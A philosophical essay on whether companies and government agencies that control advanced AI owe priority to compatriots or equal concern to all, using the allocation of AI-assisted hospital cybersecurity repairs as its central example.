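# Duties to Compatriots and Duties to Everyone for Institutions That Control Advanced AI

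## What is in dispute when a company or agency controls advanced AI?

Most people believe that they owe more to their own daughter than to a stranger's, and many believe that they also owe more to a fellow citizen than to a foreigner. Philosophers call the special duties people may have to fellow citizens, or to fellow members of a nation, duties to compatriots. The debate about these duties has mostly concerned individuals and their governments. Advanced AI extends it to controlling institutions, the companies and government agencies that decide who may use such a system, for what and on what terms. Advanced AI here means AI capable enough to change economies, security or health on the scale of electricity or the steam engine. The dispute is over whether controlling institutions should put the people of their home country first or must give equal weight to the interests of everyone their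 decisions affect.

Suppose an institution has an AI system that finds security flaws in software, but only enough engineers to confirm and repair the flaws at forty hospitals this month, and four hundred have asked for help. Some are in the institution's home country, meaning the country whose law and government have the most control over it. Others are abroad, and several of those are bigger and in worse shape. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, classes cyberattacks with natural disasters and disease outbreaks as events that can destabilise hospitals and put patients at risk. Waiting for repairs could therefore endanger patients. Which country's hospitals should the institution protect first?

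Two decisions from 2 June 2026 come close to this choice. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to ease access to cybersecurity tools for American operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals. Where appropriate, the tools were to include "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose hacking and defensive skills pass a threshold set by the government. The order made this part of an "America First cybersecurity effort". On the same day, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, with healthcare among the new sectors. Roughly 50 earlier partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security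 flaws. Anthropic chose partners by how catastrophic a successful attack on their code could be, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The contrast between the two decisions is imperfect. Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion, and neither decision forced a direct choice between a hospital at home and a needier one abroad. Helping one country can also help another, since one patch protects hospitals in both if they run the same records software. But Anthropic also reported that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, so skilled labour would stay scarce even if everyone had the model.

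Agencies often favor hospitals in their own country. In October 2026, the White House cyber office and the health department launched Project Lifeline 250 (Geller, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, 2026), a six-month pilot that connects rural hospitals in South Carolina with free security hardware and services (Rural Health Information Hub, *Cybersecurity for Rural Healthcare Facilities*, 2026). Few people would call this unjust to hospitals in Ghana. It is harder to say why it isn't unjust, and whether the same reason holds when the scarce resource is an AI system that much of the world needs and few institutions have.

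### Special, associative and general duties

A general duty is one that everyone owes to everyone else, simply as a person. A special obligation is a duty to only some people, for example because of a promise or a relationship. Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* opens with a list of the usual recipients of special obligations, which are families, friends, pupils, patients and fellow countrymen.

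A duty that benefits only one person can be either general or special, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* show. In the first, a woman at a bar learns that someone has poisoned her neighbour's drink. Her duty to warn him is general, because anyone who knew what she knows would have the same duty for the same reason. In the second, she has promised a friend to remind him, whenever he starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. Her duty to remind him is special, because the promise is part of why she has the duty and doesn't just put her in a good position to help.

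An associative duty is a special obligation that comes from belonging to a group or relationship, not from a promise or contract. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the idea its usual name, using families, friends and neighbours as examples. Seglow (2010), in *Associative Duties and Global Justice*, defends the further view that citizens who will never meet can owe each other such duties. Writers sometimes use "associative duty" and "special obligation" interchangeably, but the narrower sense of "associative duty" is useful when discussing institutions because a statute can oblige an agency to serve citizens, and a contract can oblige a company to serve customers, whether or not either institution belongs to a community in the way a daughter belongs to a family.

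Special obligations give people what philosophers call agent-relative reasons. If a girl falls into a river while her mother and a stranger are on the bank, and both can swim, both have a reason to rescue her because she will otherwise drown. That reason is agent-neutral, since anyone in a position to help would have it. The mother has a further reason, which is that the girl is her daughter. This one is agent-relative, because a full statement of it has to mention the person whose reason it is. Such reasons can also require more of people. Lange observes in *The Ethics of Partiality* that a parent may have to risk her life where a stranger need not, and that a person who can help only one of two people may have to choose her sister even if the other's need is more urgent.

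The same test sorts the reasons an institution might give for home priority, meaning any rule that gives the interests of people in the home country extra weight or an earlier turn. An agency may protect home hospitals first because it knows their systems, has the legal power to inspect them and can reach their administrators quickly. Those are good reasons, but they are agent-neutral, since a foreign agency with the same knowledge and powers would have them too. They would also no longer apply if the agency could do more good abroad. They support only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a derivatively special obligation. A consequentialist, who judges acts by the total good they produce, can accept such obligations. But if he can give x units of benefit to a friend or x + 1 units to a stranger, then, long-run side effects aside, he has to choose the stranger. A genuine associative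 duty to compatriots would still be a reason to favor them when outsiders would benefit slightly more.

### Permission, requirement and limit

People who say that an institution "should look after its own" may be making any of three claims. Suppose a home hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and a foreign hospital treats 12,000. Each patient faces the same danger, and the engineers have time for only one hospital.

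- Permission: the institution does nothing wrong if it chooses the home hospital.
- Requirement: it wrongs the home patients if it chooses the foreign hospital.
- Limit: there are things it may not do to outsiders, or needs of theirs that it may not pass over, however much its own people would gain.

None of these claims follows from either of the others. In *The Ethics of Identity*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses the difference between being permitted to act on partiality and being required to. Lange sets out four positions on the first two claims: no partiality is defensible, there are only permissions to be partial, there are only duties to be partial, or there are both. He thinks most people hold the last view about their families and friends.

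The standard defence of permissions to favour some people over others applies poorly to institutions. Philosophers argue that a person has her own life to lead, and that a morality requiring her to maximise the general good at every moment would leave no room for it. A company has no life in that sense, though its owners and staff do, and an agency spends public money under public authority. Appiah himself treats equality as an ideal for political conduct, not personal conduct, which makes an official's favouritism harder to excuse than a friend's. Anyone who thinks an institution may favour compatriots probably needs either a different defence of the permission or an argument that the institution has a duty to favour them.

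There is wide agreement that duties to compatriots have limits, but little on where those limits fall. Machiavelli wrote that when a country's safety is wholly at stake, nobody should consider whether an action is just or unjust, kind or cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) classes this as extreme patriotism and dismisses it as a rejection of morality. Less extreme views treat the duty to compatriots as pro tanto, meaning that it has weight but other duties can outweigh it.

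Cicero, whom Martha Nussbaum discusses in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2001 Bulletin* (2001), distinguished between a duty not to harm and a duty to give material aid. The duty not to harm anyone who has done no wrong is strict and holds across borders, while the duty to give aid is flexible and should favour people close to us. On this view, an agency could leave a foreign hospital off this month's list of those it helps, but could not use its AI system to break into the hospital's network. The distinction is less helpful when an agency finds a flaw in software used by foreign hospitals and keeps quiet about it so that its own spies can exploit it later. Nussbaum finds both insights and influential confusions in Cicero's account.

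### Impartial decisions and impartial rules

Moral impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, no matter whose they are, but the requirement is incomplete until someone specifies the group it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, in which a person is impartial in some respect towards some group if she acts the same way in that respect no matter which members of the group gain or lose. A health official who serves the hospitals in her minister's district first is clearly partial. An official who treats all home hospitals alike and ignores foreign ones is impartial among home hospitals but partial between home and abroad. People commonly expect judges, umpires and representatives of public institutions to be impartial, but that expectation alone does not settle whether the group includes foreigners.

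Impartiality can also apply at two levels. At the level of single decisions, the institution would compare all four hundred hospitals afresh each month and count every patient equally. At the level of rules, it would follow whichever general rule is best when everyone's interests count equally. The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows on this point, holds that impartially chosen rules may well leave considerable room for partiality. A familiar example is the rule that parents look after their own children, which has each parent favour her own child but is justified by giving every child's interests equal weight.

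A controlling institution could protect home hospitals first in every decision on the ground that the world does best when each country's institutions look after their own people. Favouring compatriots therefore does not by itself show that the institution counts foreigners for less. But the institution has to show that the rule is good for everyone, including people in countries with no comparable institution.

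Equal concern also differs from identical treatment. Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals from giving them equal treatment. A court that sent every defendant to prison for a year, innocent or guilty, would treat them identically and wrong many of them. If four hundred hospitals need repairs and there is only capacity for forty, identical treatment would give each hospital a tenth of the repairs it needs. Equal concern is compatible with going to the worst danger first, and it can even favour someone for the sake of third parties. In 1793 William Godwin argued that a rescuer at a fire should save Archbishop Fénelon before a chambermaid, even if she were the rescuer's own mother, because thousands would benefit from the books he had still to write. Many readers have recoiled from the example, but its reasoning is similar to Anthropic's reasoning for giving priority to vendors whose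 code many other organisations rely on.

### Moral cosmopolitanism

Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that all people matter equally, whatever their citizenship, and that they matter in their own right rather than as members of a nation or state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) distinguishes strict and moderate forms by how they treat duties to compatriots. Strict cosmopolitans such as Peter Singer hold that shared citizenship does not strengthen the duty to aid someone, though some of them allow a person to concentrate her charity at home. Moderate cosmopolitans such as Samuel Scheffler accept a duty to aid everyone but also special duties to compatriots. Much of the argument over AI is therefore between people who could all call themselves cosmopolitans.

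Moral cosmopolitanism does not commit anyone to a world government. A few political cosmopolitans have wanted one, such as Anacharsis Cloots, who proposed abolishing all existing states during the French Revolution. Kant asked only for a voluntary league of states. Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, combines moral cosmopolitanism with a plan to spread authority over several nested levels of government, so that no single level dominates. A company could weigh a Kenyan patient's safety equally with an American's without a world state.

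There is also dispute over how much cosmopolitanism demands of each person. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), Pogge concedes to his critic David Miller that weak versions are not distinctive and that strong ones limit associative duties implausibly far, and he defends an intermediate version. *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'* (Steinhoff 2013) notes that Pogge calls it a "non-starter" to hold that each person owes every other person equal respect and concern, and argues that Pogge's own alternative fails for much the same reasons. The obvious problem with demanding equal respect and concern is that people have children and friends. Institutions that control advanced AI have neither, so the demand might be reasonable for them even if it is unreasonable for a person.

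### What a controlling institution shares out

Hospital security is one good among several. An institution that controls advanced AI distributes at least five:

- access, or who may use the system and with what restrictions;
- protection, or whose hospitals, banks and power grids the system defends;
- income, which includes profits, wages, tax revenue and cheaper services;
- risk, or who is exposed to accidents, misuse and lost work;
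- a say in decisions about the other four.

An argument for putting compatriots first in protection may fail for access to the model or a say in decisions about it. The institution could protect a foreign hospital by scanning its software without giving the hospital access to the model. Wider access can raise the risk for everyone else, because attackers and defenders use the same skills. A say in decisions is the easiest to overlook. Under the June order, developers can volunteer to give the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The Federal Register text gives no such role to any other government, though the choice of partners affects people in many countries.

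### Companies, agencies and the sources of a duty

An agency acts under statute, with public money, and in the name of citizens who can vote out the politicians who oversee it. It can also compel people to obey. A company answers to its owners and to the law, and its staff and customers may live anywhere. An argument based on what citizens owe one another applies fairly directly to an agency, because citizens act together partly through it. The argument applies to a company only if the company is something like a fellow citizen, owes its home country a debt, or has taken on the duty by law or by promise.

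A standard complaint against associative duties, the voluntarist objection, is that nobody chooses the country of her birth and so nobody should acquire extra burdens from it. This objection is weaker against a company, because its founders chose where to register it. Companies and agencies also act together, as when they jointly choose trusted partners, and they may then have different duties regarding the same list of hospitals.

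Duties to compatriots are more controversial than duties to friends because the tie is "impersonal" (Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, 2023). Some defences derive the duty from general duties of justice, and others ground it in the relationship itself. For an institution that controls advanced AI, the duty could come from four sources. The first is shared nationality, as on David Miller's account, in which members of a nation owe one another more because of their common identity. The second is shared institutions, on the view that people who live under the same laws and pay for the same public services owe one another a fair return. The third is a legal mandate or public promise that commits the institution to serve particular people. The fourth is an efficient division of labour, as in Goodin's theory of assigned responsibility, in which duties to compatriots are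 general duties that states divide among themselves.

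## Does shared nationality give an AI company or agency duties to compatriots?

If shared nationality is a source of duties, the tie between compatriots is itself a reason to help them. An institution would have to put hospitals in its own country first even where doing so was no more efficient and repaid no debt. The argument usually starts from friendship. Most people think friends owe each other help they don't owe to strangers, and not only because friends are useful. Someone who dropped a friend for a more useful one would have misunderstood what friendship is. David Miller extends this reasoning to nations.

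### Miller's three conditions

Seven (2017), in *David Miller's Nationalism*, sets out the conditions that a relationship must meet, on Miller's account, before it gives people special duties to one another:

- It has intrinsic value, meaning value beyond whatever benefits it brings.
- It is not inherently unjust.
- The duties are integral to it, so that the relationship could not exist if the people in it did not recognise them.

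Friendship meets all three conditions. It has value beyond the favours that friends do each other, and two people who never felt bound to help each other would not be friends. It also doesn't require injustice, even if some friends rob a bank together. A criminal gang fails the test, however loyal its members are, because its purpose is unjust.

Miller thinks that nations also pass this test. On his view, a nation exists because its members believe that they belong together. It also has a history that runs across generations, a record of acting together, a homeland and a common public culture. Members don't treat it as a mutual-benefit society, since few people compare what they have paid in tax with what they have received. Recognising someone as a fellow national already involves accepting that one owes him something extra, so the duties are integral to nationality. Nations have committed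 terrible crimes, but Miller thinks the idea of a nation does not require them.

Intrinsic value is the hardest condition to establish, because people may value their nation for its own sake even if it lacks such value. Miller replies that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks they are mistaken. *Duties to nations*, a draft teaching handout, reconstructs the principle behind this reply as the claim that people who experience something as intrinsically valuable are justified in thinking that it is, unless someone can show that the experience is misleading.

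McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* describes experiments that challenge this principle. Psychologists told people that they belonged to a group who consistently overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. This alone made them favour other supposed overestimators and feel less kindly towards underestimators, even when they did not actually belong to the group. McMahan concludes that warm feelings towards fellow members need not even be evidence that the membership matters morally. This doesn't refute Miller, because nations, unlike groups of overestimators, can have a shared language and literature. But he has to identify something about nations, apart from how their members feel, that makes the tie valuable.

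### Is national partiality more like family or race?

Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or more like favouring one's race, which most people condemn. The comparison with race is uncomfortable because nations and races are both huge groups of strangers that people mostly join by birth. Bascara (2016), in *Compatriot partiality and cosmopolitan justice*, agrees with the philosophers Paul Gomberg and Simon Keller that saving one drowning stranger over another because he is a compatriot is like saving him because of his race.

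McMahan objects to racial partiality because skin colour is morally trivial and a poor guide to character. Racists usually say that they admire a certain character and that skin colour only indicates who has it, but some members of the race lack that character and many outsiders have it. Nationality is also an imperfect guide to character, although a common upbringing makes the match somewhat closer. Even a perfect match would not create duties. Two philosophers who both prize rational argument might be permitted to favour each other in some contexts, but they would have no duty to. If they did, either could end it just by converting to mysticism.

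In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, his answer to the philosopher Nils Holtug, Miller argues that having a national identity means being committed to a group of people and expecting them to return the commitment, not just sharing traits with them. He thinks it would be bizarre to rescue a fellow Swede first if all that Swedes had in common were pickled herring and IKEA furniture. But a Swede who gives priority to another Swede when pulling people out of the water sees someone who would follow the same rule if their positions were reversed.

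Miller also objects to the claim that nationality is "morally arbitrary". The phrase can mean that a person did not choose a feature, or that the feature is irrelevant to some decision. Nobody chooses their eye colour, yet it is relevant when a film script calls for a blue-eyed character. Critics of national partiality therefore have to show that nationality is irrelevant, not just that nobody chose it.

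This is a fair point about the word, but Miller needs something that nations have and races lack, and the point doesn't provide it. Reciprocity doesn't either, because members of a race could also commit themselves to rescuing one another first and expect the same in return, and most people would think worse of them for it.

Hurka's candidate is a shared history of doing good. As Bascara explains it, Hurka's argument starts from his love for his wife. He loves her partly because she is kind, intelligent and trustworthy, but if that were all, anyone else with those qualities would have the same claim on him. She is irreplaceable because the two of them have benefited each other, come through hardship and shaped each other's lives. Compatriots can have such a history too. Bascara's example is the Philippines, where hundreds of thousands of people refused to go back to school or work until a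 corrupt president resigned, and where peaceful protest ousted two presidents in her lifetime. A race, as such, has no comparable record of joint action, so shared history seems the best available answer to the racial comparison.

Bascara doesn't accept this argument, because the drowning Filipino may have stayed at home during the protests and most compatriots have never dealt with one another. Her objection is convincing against a duty to rescue one particular person, but it has less force against a duty to the nation as a whole, such as a duty to keep up a health service that earlier generations built. Her own defence of favouring compatriots covers only poor countries that the global order oppresses, where favouring compatriots is part of a people's effort to free itself. That defence could justify a health agency in such a country favouring compatriots when it decides how to use an AI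 system, but it would not justify a company in a rich country doing the same.

### The citizen who does not identify with the nation

Some citizens feel no attachment to any nation, yet the state still taxes them for the benefit of their compatriots. *Duties to nations* points out that an account based on attachment cannot explain why they should pay, an objection it credits to the political theorist R. Child. Seven reports Miller's reply that these people could find value in nationality if they wanted to, and that they are missing something significant if they don't. Seven finds the second claim much less convincing than the first, which is reasonable, since a person can have a full life with her family, her union and her chess club.

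Another reply is that the duties bind only people who endorse their membership. *Do Obligations to Co-nationals Constrain Effective Altruism?* (Davis, 2025) attributes this view to the philosopher Massimo Renzo. The reply removes the objection, but it lets a citizen escape her duties by ceasing to care. It would also be useless to a government. Many Scots identify with a nation that has no state of its own, and an agency in London could hardly order its list of hospitals by which nation the patients identify with.

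Andrew Mason, in *Special obligations to compatriots* (1997), looks for the valuable relationship in citizenship instead. He borrows from Joseph Raz's account of friendship, in which friendship is good in itself and the obligations between friends are part of what makes it good. If an ideal of citizenship works the same way, citizens may owe it to one another to take part in public life and to give some priority to each other's needs. Someone who feels no attachment to the country is still a citizen, so Mason avoids the problem of the unattached. He can also answer the racial comparison, because citizens make laws together as members of a race do not. But his account excludes long-term foreign residents, although they pay the same taxes and use the same hospitals.

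Seth Lazar's *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* starts from a demanding view of citizenship, in which citizens do justice to one another through shared institutions. He argues that this relationship is valuable in itself because it supports self-respect. Someone with a vote, a fair share and the protection of the courts knows that others regard her as an equal.

But Lazar thinks that the relationship supports only one associative duty, which is to protect and improve the shared institutions, since they face threats from corrupt politicians, terrorists and hostile governments. The value of the relationship cannot explain why citizens owe justice to one another and not to foreigners. On his account, the relationship consists entirely of doing justice, so the explanation would be circular. The relationship also does not support a general duty to favour fellow citizens, because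 two people remain fellow citizens in the full sense even if one of them helps a foreigner when the other could also have used the help.

So the versions that rely least on national feeling cope best with the objections, and Lazar's supports something much narrower than home priority. McMahan, who is even further from Miller, thinks compatriots do have special duties to each other but bases them on fair play and gratitude for benefits received.

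### What would make a company a compatriot?

Even if compatriots owe one another more than they owe foreigners, a company has the same duty only if it is a compatriot too, and it is not obvious what that would mean. An AI company might be registered in Delaware and have its headquarters in London. Half of its engineers might come from India and China, its biggest shareholders might be funds in Norway and Japan, and most of its users might live in none of these countries. It is unclear which country's people would be its compatriots.

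Registration is the clearest marker of a company's nationality, but it is probably the weakest basis for a duty to compatriots. Founders choose where to register for legal and tax reasons, and they can often change the registration with some paperwork. Seven quotes Miller's view that an association people entered "purely for instrumental reasons" could not work as a national community does. Ownership is also a poor basis, because shares can be sold in seconds and a duty that moved with them could not guide anyone. Headquarters and staff are a stronger basis because they involve people who live and work in a particular place, but they may tie a company more closely to a city than to a country. If users are what count, a company with customers everywhere has compatriots everywhere, which leaves little of the idea of home priority.

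Real companies are often less scattered than this one. When a company's registration, offices, owners and most of its staff are in one country, we readily call it American or French. We can then say where it is and which courts have jurisdiction over it, but not that it has the relationship with compatriots that Miller describes, where each side is committed to the other and expects the same commitment in return. Most American customers would switch to a better foreign model without feeling disloyal, and most companies would expect them to switch.

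Hurka's argument applies to a company more easily than Miller's does, because a company can do good alongside other people for years. But it shares that history with its partners. Anthropic's partners in finding software flaws share a record of useful work with it, and they are spread over many countries. A hospital in Ohio that has never dealt with Anthropic has no part in that record. If shared history creates duties here, a foreign partner has a stronger claim on the company than a compatriot it has never worked with.

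### Do employees' duties pass to the company?

A company might have duties to compatriots even if it has no nationality of its own. Its engineers and directors are citizens of particular countries, and if each of them has duties to compatriots, the company might inherit those duties.

An institution doesn't acquire a duty just because all its members have it. Suppose every teacher at a school is also a parent with a duty to put her own child first. That doesn't give the school a duty to put teachers' children first, and other parents would have a serious complaint if it did so. The teachers have these duties as parents, and they did not set up the school to carry them out.

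National duties raise a further difficulty because employees come from different countries. If the American engineers' duties pass to the company, so do the Indian engineers' duties, and together these duties no longer favour one home country. The company could count only the duties of the majority, or only those of the directors, but it would need a reason other than their nationality.

Special duties can also be limited to a setting. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* gives the example of colleagues. A person has reason to promote a colleague's interests only within their shared working life, and that reason lapses if the colleague takes another job, even in the same field. Duties to compatriots might similarly apply when someone votes, pays tax or serves on a jury, but not when she decides whose software her employer will repair next.

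A judge whose brother is the defendant has to hand the case to someone else, and a surgeon on call may not treat her cousin before a stranger who is in greater danger. Both still have family ties, but they hold positions in which other people need to be able to rely on them regardless of those ties. Appiah similarly observes that a referee's impartiality would not be a virtue in a husband or wife. An engineer who quietly moved her home town's hospital up the repair list would be abusing her position, and favoring her country's hospitals in the same way would hardly be better.

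The comparison is limited because somebody else decides who comes before a judge or into a surgeon's hospital. An employee's duty to set aside her own loyalties therefore shows only that a company policy of home priority would need some basis other than the loyalties of the staff. It doesn't show that the policy must cover the whole world equally.

Those loyalties can still matter to the staff. An engineer might refuse to build a tool that would endanger her own country's power grid, and she might be right to resign over it. The company would then have a practical reason to change its plans, because it needs engineers, but her duty would not become the company's duty.

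### The entrepreneur with something to give away

Davis discusses the private case most directly. He writes about social entrepreneurs, who run a business and also want it to do good, and who have to choose between people with ties to the business and strangers whom the same money would help more. In one of his examples, a hurricane devastates a supermarket chain's home city. The chain has prospered there but has never promised to help in a disaster. The question is whether it owes the city relief before it gives anything to a poorer place.

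His answer is no. He accepts that unchosen ties may give a company good reasons to help, but denies that they create obligations. He understands an obligation as something other people can hold you to. For example, if you promised to meet me for lunch and don't appear, I can call and ask where you are. But if you only notice that I am eating alone, you may have an excellent reason to join me, but I can't complain if you don't.

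Davis thinks that defenders of associative duties look at cases only from the helper's side. When a friend is stranded at a bus stop, I may feel that I must go and help. But if I am the one stranded, I will probably ask politely and add that I can get home some other way. So feeling that I must help does not show that my friend is entitled to demand it. If both sides do accept that one may demand help from the other, Davis argues, they have something like a promise, and the duty no longer comes from the association alone.

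The bus-stop case is less decisive than Davis needs. People often don't demand what they have a right to, because insisting would be rude or would damage the friendship. Someone might well resent a friend who refused to come despite having nothing else to do and no excuse, and Davis says resentment is one way people hold each other to account. He replies that even a few cases in which the two viewpoints differ would break the inference from "I must" to "I am obliged". That is true, but it defeats only one argument for associative duties and leaves open whether there is a better one.

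His conclusion about companies doesn't depend on settling this. Someone who is certain that friends have associative duties can still doubt that a company is enough like a friend or a fellow national to have them. Davis's test is also useful on its own. A rural hospital in Ohio could ask an American AI company for help. If the company instead repaired a larger and more exposed hospital in Accra, the Ohio hospital's managers could be disappointed, but it is hard to see what would entitle them to feel wronged unless they had a contract, a promise or a law to point to.

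This leaves a company free to concentrate its giving near home, as Verizon did when it supported a relief fund after Hurricane Sandy struck the area around its headquarters, or to send everything to where it does the most good. But Davis is writing about corporate giving, and much of what a controlling institution does isn't giving. Suppose a company learns that criminals are already exploiting a flaw in hospital software and decides which hospitals to warn today. The hospitals it leaves until next week face a danger that it could have reduced with an email. The freedom to choose who receives gifts doesn't obviously extend to choosing whom to warn, and neither does a permission to favour compatriots that rests on that freedom.

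### Agencies and the duties of citizens

A government agency has a clear nationality because it belongs to a state. Lazar describes the liberal state as the citizens' "corporate agent", through which they carry out their duties to one another. If that is right, duties can pass from members to the institution in a way that they can't in a company. The duties would come from the citizens rather than the staff, so an official who was born abroad, or who feels no attachment to the nation, would have the same job as her most patriotic colleague.

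But an agency can inherit only the duties that citizens have. Lazar sees these as duties to protect the institutions through which citizens treat one another as equals. On this view, an agency with an AI system that finds security flaws would have an associative reason to secure its own country's courts and electoral registers before those of other countries. It would have the same reason to put a domestic hospital first only if an attack threatened the public health service as a whole. Mason's view would favor domestic hospitals even without such a threat, because it gives priority to fellow citizens' needs, which include medical care.

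Citizens also have general duties, including a duty not to harm foreigners and some duty to help those in desperate need. If the state and its agencies act for citizens, they should carry out these duties as well as the duties citizens owe one another.

When a home hospital and a somewhat larger foreign one are in the same danger, shared nationality does not require a company to choose the home hospital. At most, it leaves the company some freedom to do so when the repairs are a gift. If Mason is right about citizenship, an agency has a pro tanto duty to choose the home hospital. If Lazar is right, the agency has that duty only if the hospital's failure would damage the institutions that citizens share, and any general preference for home patients needs a different justification.

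## Do shared laws, taxes and public support create a debt to the home country?

Several philosophers think that people who obey the same state's laws, pay its taxes and rely on its courts have special obligations to one another, even if they feel no attachment to their country. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base these obligations on the state's use of force to uphold its laws, Andrea Sangiovanni on what residents contribute to public services, and Richard Vernon on the dangers people face when they live together under a powerful state. A simpler argument, often made about AI companies, is that they owe their country for research money, infrastructure, security and courts. This argument treats the duty as a debt, so we can ask how large the debt is and whether the company has already paid it.

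### The argument from coercion

The coercion argument answers a puzzle in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought it unjust for wealth and opportunity to depend on things people can't control, such as their parents' class, but he applied this only within a society. People can't control their country of birth either, and *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, asks why Rawls's reasoning doesn't lead to cosmopolitanism.

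Blake (2001), in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy*, answers that shared political and legal institutions need a special justification. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, describes the fuller version in Blake's later book, which runs roughly as follows:

- Everyone, at home or abroad, has a claim to an autonomous life. This takes the capacity to choose, an adequate range of options and freedom from domination.
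- A state threatens the autonomy of the people under it, because it backs its criminal and property law with punishment.
- People also need those laws, since nobody can plan a life without settled rules. The state should therefore keep its powers but justify them to each person it coerces.
- To justify them to the people who do worst under its rules, the state has to show that they would do no better under any alternative.

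Residents can therefore object to having less than other residents. Foreigners have a claim to the minimum that an autonomous life requires, but not to an equal share. Blake denies that this means caring more about compatriots. He thinks the same liberal principle has different implications in different settings.

Nagel adds a second condition, that the state must act in the name of the people it coerces. Citizens then both make the law and are subject to it, and they share responsibility for the inequalities it allows. Miklosi's *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016) fills in the reasoning. Suppose millions of people each make a harmless choice about where to shop, and a region ends up poor as a result. No single shopper is to blame, but if the shoppers belong to a group that can make and enforce central decisions, the group can be responsible for the outcome. A state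 is such a group and the world market is not, so on Nagel's view inequality between countries isn't unjust, however large it is, and only a duty of humanitarian aid remains.

An agency that repairs hospital software with public money falls under this argument because it acts for a body that makes law. If the agency always served city hospitals first, a rural hospital could demand a justification, and the fact that city hospitals have richer patients wouldn't be one. But the rural hospital's claim is to a fair share of a public service relative to other hospitals in the home country. It doesn't require the agency to fix a minor flaw at home before a deadly one abroad. Foreign patients also have a claim to the minimum, and someone whose hospital is about to lose its intensive care systems may soon fall below it.

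Blake's argument also applies to a different group than Mason's account of citizenship does. A Ghanaian nurse living in Ohio is subject to the same statutes as her neighbours, so the state owes her the same justification, although Blake writes of "links of citizenship".

### Borders and trade

States also coerce foreigners, most obviously by turning them away at the border. Nagel replies that border guards don't act in the foreigner's name or ask her to accept the law, so the state owes her no justification. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, finds this implausible. A highwayman doesn't claim to act in his victim's name either, but that doesn't excuse him from justifying the robbery.

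Blake's better reply is that border control is a different kind of coercion and needs a different justification. Someone turned away at an airport goes home to another state's courts, police and property law, so the refusal controls much less of her life than a whole legal system does. This is a reasonable ground for owing her less than a resident, but not for owing her nothing.

Trade is harder for Blake to deal with. Farm subsidies in Europe and the United States lower the incomes of farmers in poorer countries. Governments compete for capital by cutting taxes, which leaves each less able to pay for its welfare state. Nobody threatens the foreign farmers, and states join bodies such as the World Trade Organization voluntarily, so defenders of the coercion argument conclude that none of this is coercion. Valentini thinks they focus on the way a state restricts freedom and overlook other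 ways that need justifying just as much.

She distinguishes two broader kinds of coercion. In interactional coercion, a person or organisation foreseeably and avoidably makes someone more than trivially less free than they would have been without the intervention. In systemic coercion, a system of rules imposes such restrictions, and the people who sustain the system share responsibility for them. The world economy is systemically coercive on this definition, so she concludes that principles of socioeconomic justice apply worldwide as well as within states. Miklosi reaches a similar conclusion from Nagel's own premises. He argues that Nagel's link between legitimate authority and justice leads to standards for the state system as a whole, not for each state separately.

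Sangiovanni doubts that coercion matters here at all. He imagines a just state in which a terrorist attack disables the police and army for several years. Most people go on obeying the law out of solidarity, the legislature meets, and courts settle disputes. Some rich citizens then announce that they no longer have to pay the high taxes that kept shares roughly equal, because nobody is forcing them. Most of us would think they still owe the money. Blake replies that a subtler threat remains, because people who break the law risk losing its protection. Sangiovanni then changes the example so that nothing happens to those who stop paying, and the rich group's argument looks no better. His objection seems right to me as a reason to reject coercion as a necessary condition. But residents still have duties to one another, and these now seem to rest more on fair play than on force.

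### Does control of an indispensable system amount to coercion?

Valentini's definition of interactional coercion covers companies, even though they don't make law and can't imprison anyone. Her example is a chief executive who dismisses half the staff. Even if he has excellent reasons, such as saving the firm, he owes the staff an explanation because he has knowingly restricted their freedom. An AI company whose system hospitals can't do without might owe its users a similar explanation.

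Whether denying a hospital access to an AI system is coercion depends largely on how the hospital came to need it. Suppose a hospital has used an AI company's model to monitor its network for two years and has dismissed its own security staff. If the company then cuts off access with a week's notice, this looks like coercion in Valentini's sense, because the company could foresee and avoid the damage. Suppose a second hospital asked for access and never got it. It would also have had no model if the company had never existed, so the refusal alone leaves it as free as before. That changes if criminals get hold of the model, because the company's work has then put the second hospital in more danger than it would otherwise have faced.

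Threats to withdraw the system are another difficult case. Suppose the company tells a hospital to hand over its patients' records or lose the model. Blake uses a moral baseline, so a proposal is coercive only if it would leave someone worse off than she morally ought to be. We would then have to know whether the company owed the hospital access before we could call the threat coercive, so we couldn't use the coercion to show that access is owed.

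Sangiovanni points out that this baseline also creates a problem for domestic law. If a state fairly punishes murderers, it leaves them no worse off than they ought to be, so its criminal law would not be coercive, although criminal law is Blake's main example of coercion. Valentini avoids both problems by leaving morality out of the baseline. The drawback is that many ordinary acts then count as coercive, though she stresses that coercion in her sense is often justified.

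Even on her broad definition, a company coerces only the people who depend on its system or whom its system endangers. That group includes a clinic in Nairobi that runs on the company's model, but it may not include a hospital in Ohio that uses a competitor's. Nagel's version gives the company no duties of this kind, because a company doesn't issue its terms of service in its users' name. So the case for home priority weakens as a company comes closer to coercing people.

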